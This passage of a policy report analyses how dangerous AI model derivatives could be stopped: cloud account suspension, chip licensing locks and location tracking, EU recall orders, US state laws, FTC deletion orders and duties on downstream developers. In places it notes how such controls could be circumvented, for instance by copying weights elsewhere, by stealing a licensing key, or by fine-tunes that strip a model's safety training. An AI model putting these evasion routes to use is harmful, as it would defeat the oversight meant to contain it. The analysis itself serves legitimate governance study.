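A cloud company first needs to know who its customers are. Under SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an operator of a large computing cluster would have had to obtain a customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It would also have had to log the internet address and time of each access, and keep records of these steps for seven years. These duties would have covered only very large customers. Someone renting a single processor may need only an email address and a payment card, and may rent it from a reseller that the cloud company knows only as one large account.

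The cloud company will find it harder to tell what a customer is running. It can measure how many processors the customer uses, for how long, and how much data they exchange. Training a large model keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks with constant traffic between them, while the load on a model in everyday use rises and falls with its users' requests. These patterns suggest the type of work but not which model is involved. To identify the model, the company would have to look through the customer's files or memory. Its contract may forbid this, and the protected hardware used for encrypted weights would prevent it, so the company will probably learn about a dangerous derivative from a complaint.

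Suspending the account takes minutes. The cloud company stops the machines, blocks the customer's logins, and can keep the stored files as evidence. But the customer may have a copy elsewhere. A 35 GB model takes less than five minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and other cloud companies may not hear about the suspension.

Anyone, including the original developer, can ask a cloud company to suspend a customer, but the company doesn't have to agree. Cloud contracts commonly allow suspension for illegal or harmful use, so the company can act on its own judgement. It may want good evidence first, because it would lose a paying customer and could be sued if the complaint were wrong. If it sells its own AI models, it may have a commercial reason to believe complaints about a rival.

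A court with jurisdiction over the company, or a government agency with the necessary legal authority, can order a suspension. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a proposal to let the US Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train. If such a law covered cloud companies as well as developers, the department could have a derivative stopped even if its owner refused.

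### Why training is easier to stop than use

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per weight. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone, or 42 GB in this case. One Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory and cost about $25,000 when they wrote, so a small firm can run such a model on a single card.

As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to produce a token and about six to train on one. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.

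| Task | Operations | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model at SB 1047's threshold | 10²⁶ | About 100,000 H100s (10²⁰ operations per second) for 11.6 days |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | One H100 for 70 minutes |
| Write a 1,000-token answer with that model | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | One H100 for about 20 seconds |

The first two times assume that the processors run at their theoretical maximum. At a more realistic 40%, the training run would take 29 days and the fine-tune about three hours. The third assumes 50 tokens per second, because a card serving one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

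Training such a large model requires a huge number of processors in one place, or in a few closely linked places, where a cloud company can hardly miss them. The developer can't easily split the training among unconnected suppliers, because the processors have to keep sharing their results. A derivative already in use is much easier to spread across suppliers, because a firm can rent one graphics card from each of ten companies and run a separate copy on every card.

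Fine-tuning is closer to using a model than to training one in how much computing power it needs. The fine-tuning job that removed Llama 2-Chat's safeguards was far too small for a cloud company to notice from the amount of computing alone.

### The US rule on rented chips

The United States now regulates access to rented chips, but to limit China's access to computing power, not to stop dangerous derivatives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give access to a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

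The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At full speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers much smaller training runs than SB 1047's cluster clause did. It can also cover large services, since 750 H100s could run 750 copies of the 70-billion-weight model. A customer with 100 H100s would be well below the threshold.

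Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centres that work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between two linked sites. The rule applies even if a data centre starts serving a restricted company only after buying the chips. Centres already doing this must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers computing power that someone else rents to train or supply models for restricted companies.

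Chip suppliers have to ask about a data centre's customers and their owners. If the centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve this warning sign before proceeding (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A data centre that doesn't cooperate may get no more chips, which gives it a much stronger incentive to identify its customers than a complaint from a model's developer would.

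The rule depends almost entirely on who the customer is. A restricted company needs a licence to run even a harmless model above the threshold, while an American company can run a dangerous derivative without one. The only exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

It's also uncertain whether the Commerce Department has the power to regulate computing services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau previously advised that export rules didn't cover them, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

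### Chips that need a renewed licence

A cloud company can suspend only its own customers, but a lock built into the chip could also disable machines in private buildings. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he wanted regulators to require tracking of exported chips and to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

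A renewable licence could work as follows. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The licensing authority keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign a short message containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance, such as 30 days or a fixed number of operations. The chip checks the signature and runs until it has used up the allowance. Nobody can change the message without invalidating the signature. The identity number stops the owner from using the licence on another chip, and the serial number stops them from using it twice. The owner could load the message from a memory stick, so the chip wouldn't need a permanent connection.

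A lock that counts operations doesn't rely on a clock that the owner might turn back, but it is much weaker against ordinary use. Thirty days at full speed is about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations for an H100. A chip training a model would use up that allowance in a month or two, but the same chip answering one user at 50 tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight model would take almost 12 years. A lock meant to stop derivatives would therefore need an allowance measured in days and a clock that its owner can't alter.

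The designers would also have to decide what the chip does when its licence lapses. If it stops immediately, it may interrupt a hospital's work. If it only refuses to restart, a server that nobody restarts could keep running for months. Slowing the chip down would be less disruptive, but a slow derivative can still give dangerous answers.

Such a licence can't single out one model. The signed message identifies a chip, and the chip multiplies matrices the same way whether they belong to a dangerous fine-tune or a translation tool. Checking the weights against a list of banned models wouldn't help much, because changing a single weight gives a file a different checksum. A chip could instead run only approved models, but then every volunteer's fine-tune would need approval. Otherwise the authority has to find which chip a derivative runs on and disable everything on it, and the derivative's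 owner may move the file to another chip.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

The bill closest to becoming law would locate chips but not disable them. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, was introduced in May 2025 and passed a House committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On December 3, 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

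An early version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted several ways of doing this, including regular inspections, certificates from a US company that controls the chips, and signals exchanged with a trusted server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, explains that the last method uses a signal's travel time to locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip to a chip 50 miles away takes at least 0.8 milliseconds. Someone with a chip in Shenzhen could not pretend it was next to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, because the chip's reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

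In its August 5, 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. China had summoned the company a week earlier over US tracking proposals, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Nvidia's main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that encrypted messages but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also pointed out that its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

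The argument about a single point of failure applies to chip licences as much as to the key servers for encrypted weights. Someone who stole the private key could also issue unlimited licences. The Clipper comparison is weaker, because a publicly documented licence needn't be secret or let anyone read a customer's data. The point about scanners is a good reason to exempt their chips, though a hospital could still depend on a model in a data centre that the law covered. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can turn off.

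Nvidia has shifted its position on tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. On November 30 it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify their chips' location, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. This goes further than the optional software Nvidia defended in 2025, but it is still a way to find chips, not to turn them off.

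### Relying on hardware when the developer has no control

Cloud companies have practical advantages in shutting down a derivative that its developer can't reach. They don't need a revocable licence, a copyright in the weights or proof of which base model the derivative came from. They already have some record of the customer and can act before a court has settled who owns what. They could also stop a stolen closed model if the thief rented machines. Cutting off computing power works best against the derivatives that reach the most people, because a service with many users needs many processors, and its owner usually rents them.

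But some of the worst uses need very little computing. A single card can produce a set of instructions for a weapon in under a minute. Many suitable cards are already privately owned, and if Nvidia is right that they contain no kill switch, a licensing law for new chips wouldn't affect them. It also wouldn't affect machines with chips made outside US control. In October, according to Infobae, Nvidia described the smuggling of controlled US products as "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already had. Nvidia had an interest in playing down smuggling, but a large existing stock would limit what a US lock could achieve.

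Cutting off computing power would also harm unrelated users. Suspending an account can stop a company's payroll system as well as its fine-tune, and disabling a shared chip can affect customers who have no connection to the derivative. Users also lose privacy when cloud companies keep identity records and access logs for years. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that some technology policy experts objected even to location tracking, partly because it could lead to more intrusive controls on chips.

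Cloud suspension seems justified despite these drawbacks for a large service built on a model shown to be dangerous, particularly if the cloud provider can stop the affected machines without stopping others and the customer can challenge the decision quickly. Chip licensing is much harder to justify as a way to stop derivatives. It might slow a rival's next big training run, but a firm like E, which runs its fine-tune on one card in its own office, could keep running it unless the authority knew which card to disable.

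## Recall orders and downstream duties in current law

Laws differ on who must act to stop a dangerous model. The European Union can now order the original developer to recall a model. US state laws passed since SB 1047 mainly require developers to produce plans and reports. Other rules make whoever runs the system responsible for stopping it. US regulators have also made companies delete models built on unlawfully gathered data.

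### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly foundation models. A "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

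The Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims at the system's return to the provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. Recall is therefore meant to stop the system's operation as well as its distribution.

Both definitions apply to an AI system, meaning a working product, and not to the model inside it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments left them unchanged. Yet the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to have a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A court would probably apply the definitions to models as well, since the Act offers no others.

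The wording would still leave gaps. A recall is defined as a measure "aiming to" disable the product, so a provider that made a serious attempt might comply even if copies kept running. The definition also covers only products supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy may fall outside it.

The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. Article 93 says it may "request" these measures, but the Act lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that had done everything it could about copies on other people's machines would have a good defence, because it would be hard to call the failure negligent.

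Before making a request, the Commission can demand information and evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code, according to a summary of the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 doesn't set that condition for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

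The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This process gives a developer more opportunity to respond than Anthropic had with the Fable 5 directive, though it may take longer. The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 sets no minimum notice, so the Commission could probably move quickly in an emergency.

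### What the Code of Practice asks after an incident

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet the EU AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

A developer that follows the Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the shortest deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows more time to report deaths and other serious harm. The Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious breach.

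Reporting an incident doesn't stop the model, but a separate part of the Code requires the developer to judge whether the model's risks are acceptable and, if they aren't, to take immediate corrective action (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The steps the Code lists include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer could therefore have to switch off its hosted model before the Commission asked, but under risk limits it had largely written itself.

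The developer also has to hear about the incident, which is unlikely with a private fine-tune like E.

### A recall order and the six descendants

Suppose the Commission asked the developer in the earlier example to recall its base model.

| Descendant | What the developer could do | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| A, a fine-tune on the developer's servers | Switch it off | Nothing |
| B, a product that calls the hosted model | Refuse its requests | The product, if its owner changes to another model |
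| C, the bank's copy on a closed network | Tell the bank to stop, and end its contract if the terms allow | The copy, until the bank's staff turn it off |
| D, a volunteer's published fine-tune | Take down the base model's page and ask the hub to remove D | Every copy already downloaded |
| E, a company's private fine-tune | Publish a warning and revoke the licence if it can | The fine-tune |
| F, a competitor's distilled model | Close the competitor's account | The whole model |

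The order may not cover D and E. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission treats a model as the same model no matter what its provider does to it after the main training run. It adds that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. An order to recall "the model" might therefore cover only the developer's own versions.

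F is easier to deal with in law than in practice. If the competitor offers its model in the EU, it is probably the provider of a separate general-purpose model, and the Commission can send it a separate recall order. This applies even if the competitor is based outside the EU, though collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult.

A withdrawal also covers only the EU market. The developer could leave the weights on a server for American users, and a European could get a copy from one of those users.

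### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission can send an order to the maker of a derivative if that person is also a provider. The Act doesn't say when modifying a model makes someone a provider, so the Commission proposed a test in the 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines take this to be the case when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation:

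C_mod > C_base / 3

C_mod is the number of operations used for the modification, and C_base is the number used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold for C_mod is 10²⁵.

A modifier may not know or be able to estimate how much computation the original model took. In that case, if the base model has systemic risk, as this one presumably does, the guidelines replace C_base with the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, which lowers the cutoff for becoming a provider to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A firm that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations would be a provider if the developer had kept its figure secret, but not if the developer had published it. A developer can therefore shift duties onto its largest modifiers by withholding the figure.

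Very few fine-tunes come near either threshold. Reaching 10²⁵ operations with a 70-billion-weight base model takes about 24 trillion tokens of further training, which would take a thousand H100s 116 days at their theoretical maximum speed. The 10-million-token fine-tune described in the previous section is below that threshold by a factor of about 2.4 million. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

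SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas the EU's threshold scales with the size of the base model. The Commission reasons that training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. The EU's approach is fair to modifiers, but it doesn't make computation a good measure of danger.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Davidson and colleagues on improving finished models. Most of the methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If those results hold for current models, a threshold of one-third of the original training computation will miss most of the modifications that make a model much more capable,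 as well as the cheap ones that remove its safeguards.

Someone could also fall under the rule by accident. Under the guidelines, a model's maker who combines existing weights should count the computation that produced them. If that also applies to modifications, a volunteer who averaged two fine-tunes of the 3 × 10²⁵ model on a home computer could cross the threshold without training anything. The Commission probably didn't intend this, and its guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

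A modifier that does cross the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties and has two weeks to notify the Commission. Its technical documentation only has to cover the changes it made. It also becomes a provider, so the Commission can send it a recall order.

### Who answers for a smaller fine-tune

Suppose company E uses about 10¹⁸ operations to fine-tune the model that was trained with 3 × 10²⁵. This is far below the threshold, so E isn't the provider of a general-purpose model. The guidelines don't expressly say who the provider of the fine-tuned model is.

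The Commission thinks that, above the one-third line, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification changes the systemic risk. This reasoning implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them when it assesses its own model. That duty to consider likely fine-tunes before release doesn't make the original provider responsible for E's particular fine-tune, which may have no provider under the rules for models.

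Hosted fine-tunes like A are different because the developer keeps the weights. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model through an online fine-tuning service, so A probably counts as the developer's own model, whatever the customer put in the training examples. SB 1047's drafters used control in a similar way and also left the details open.

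The volunteer who published D may also have no duties under the Act, because it applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A company that gives away a fine-tune to attract customers meets that description, but a hobbyist may not.

One EU rule covers small modifications regardless of how much computation they used. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems offered for creating such material, systems offered without reasonable measures to prevent it, and businesses that use a system to create it. A company that sells access to a fine-tuned image generator of this kind is itself breaking the law, so an authority doesn't have to go through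 the developer of the base model.

### State laws after SB 1047

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and doesn't require developers to be able to shut down a model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover the 3 × 10²⁵-operation model or its descendants.

Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. If a developer commits in its plan to switching off a model in certain circumstances, it must do so or risk a penalty of up to $1 million, but the plan doesn't have to include such a commitment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

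SB 53 dropped SB 1047's category of derivatives, but its definition of a covered model still mentions fine-tuning. The operations counted toward the 10²⁶ threshold include the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's covered model has itself trained one and must publish a report about it. Or the clause could only stop a developer from splitting its own training into stages to stay under the threshold. The second reading seems more natural, since the first would cover even a hobbyist who trains an adapter for a covered model.

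New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it also covered some distilled models if they cost enough to make. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, but like SB 53, it has no equivalent of full shutdown.

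These laws may make a shutdown more likely, because a developer that reports an incident will have to explain how it responded. But neither law requires the developer to shut down a derivative, even one on its own servers.

### Duties on whoever runs the system

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, divide duties between the provider and the user. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to *Art. 20 AI Act*, a reprint with a summary from the German data protection firm DATUREX. The provider must also design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

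An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use and tell the provider if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk. If the bank in example C used its copy to decide who gets a loan, this duty would fall on the bank, whose staff can reach the machine. The duty would also cover a private fine-tune like E that screened job applicants, even if the original developer did not know the fine-tune existed.

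These duties cover only high-risk uses, and the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most of those uses and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Using a fine-tune to write malicious code isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the fine-tune's owner would be unlikely to suspend it anyway. National authorities have a broader power to order a provider or a business user to withdraw or recall a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but they have to find the system first.

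Montana considered a more direct duty in an early version of its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The enacted text appears to require only that these users have a risk management policy. Even the early version concerned the AI's control over the infrastructure, so a water company could have complied by disconnecting the model from its pumps and leaving the model running.

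China also puts the duty on whoever offers the service. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user, limit their access or cut it off. A company that runs a public chatbot on its own fine-tune of Qwen has these duties itself and can carry them out without Alibaba's help. The rules don't cover a company that uses a model only internally, so they wouldn't apply to a private fine-tune like E.

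### Orders to delete models built on unlawful data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies destroy models, which goes further than switching them off. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The order required Everalbum to delete the face data it had taken from users' photos without their consent, along with "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information it had collected from users.

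The words "in part" matter for derivatives. If a company trains a base model on unlawful data and then fine-tunes it on lawful data, it has still developed the fine-tune partly with the unlawful data. The same is true of a merge that includes the base model's weights. A separate LoRA adapter is a harder case because its maker trained it only on the new data, but the base model's weights shaped the result. A distilled model is connected to the unlawful data through the original model's answers, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

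Everalbum had to delete only what it held. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, also covered copies held by others. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models derived from them, identify the outside companies that had received either, and instruct those companies to delete them too. Unlike Rite Aid, a developer that had published its weights could not list everyone who had received them.

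Such an order against a foundation model would permanently eliminate the developer's own copies and hosted fine-tunes like A. The bank would be told to delete C, and D and E would probably survive. Both companies agreed to their orders in settlements, so no court has decided how far "in part" extends, and neither case involved a large model that thousands of other people had built on. The remedy also depends on how a company got its data, so it can't be used against a dangerous model that was trained lawfully.

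### The case for regulating downstream developers

If the original developer can't stop a derivative, lawmakers could put duties on whoever made it, so that the regulator could order that person to stop. Williams and colleagues argue that without such duties, a downstream developer can undo the safeguards that the law made the original developer build, and the regulator can't intervene directly. A company could even set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

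Placing duties on downstream developers would also give the regulator many more people to supervise. Williams and colleagues note that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. The numbers are much higher on model hubs. Spending one hour on each of the 170,000 declared derivatives of Qwen would take one full-time employee about 100 years.

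Many of these developers also know little about the model they are changing. They may not know how the original developer trained it, or notice when their own fine-tuning weakens its safeguards. A customer with only online access may be unable to restore those safeguards. A strict duty could punish developers for something they had no practical way to discover.

Rules designed for dangerous changes to a model would also burden harmless ones. Someone who quantizes a model to fit on a laptop, or fine-tunes it to write in Welsh, might have to test for biological and cyber risks first. A large company could afford that, but a start-up or a volunteer might give up. Williams and colleagues warn that this would concentrate the market further. They concede that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the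 harm.

The alternatives also have problems. Lawmakers could make original developers screen their customers and restrict what people may change. That can work for hosted models, though it may encourage developers to store users' conversations or prohibit modification altogether. Most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. Courts could leave the matter to ordinary liability law, which burdens nobody until harm occurs. But victims may struggle to prove who was careless, and a lawsuit would come too late to stop the model.

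Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, and adding downstream duties if modified models keep causing harm. They sketch a test that would exempt most people who modify models. The downstream duties would apply only if the law already regulated the base model. The modifier must also have significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Modifiers who met both conditions would have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken effective measures to reduce it.

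This filter is much better targeted than the EU's one-third threshold. It would cover a $200 fine-tune that strips the safety training from a regulated model, but not the Welsh fine-tune or most quantized copies. It would miss accidental removal of safeguards, unless the modifier had reason to suspect it. It also depends on what the modifier knew, which is harder to prove than how many processors they used, although an "uncensored" label from the model's maker is fairly good evidence.

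Registration would do little about the most worrying group, anonymous uploaders who deliberately remove safeguards, because they wouldn't register. It would be more useful for companies that sell access to models without these safeguards. These companies have customers, bank accounts and usually a cloud provider, so a regulator that knew about them could order them to stop and expect them to comply. A repair deadline like California's for missing AI marks could apply to them without burdening the thousands of people who make harmless changes.
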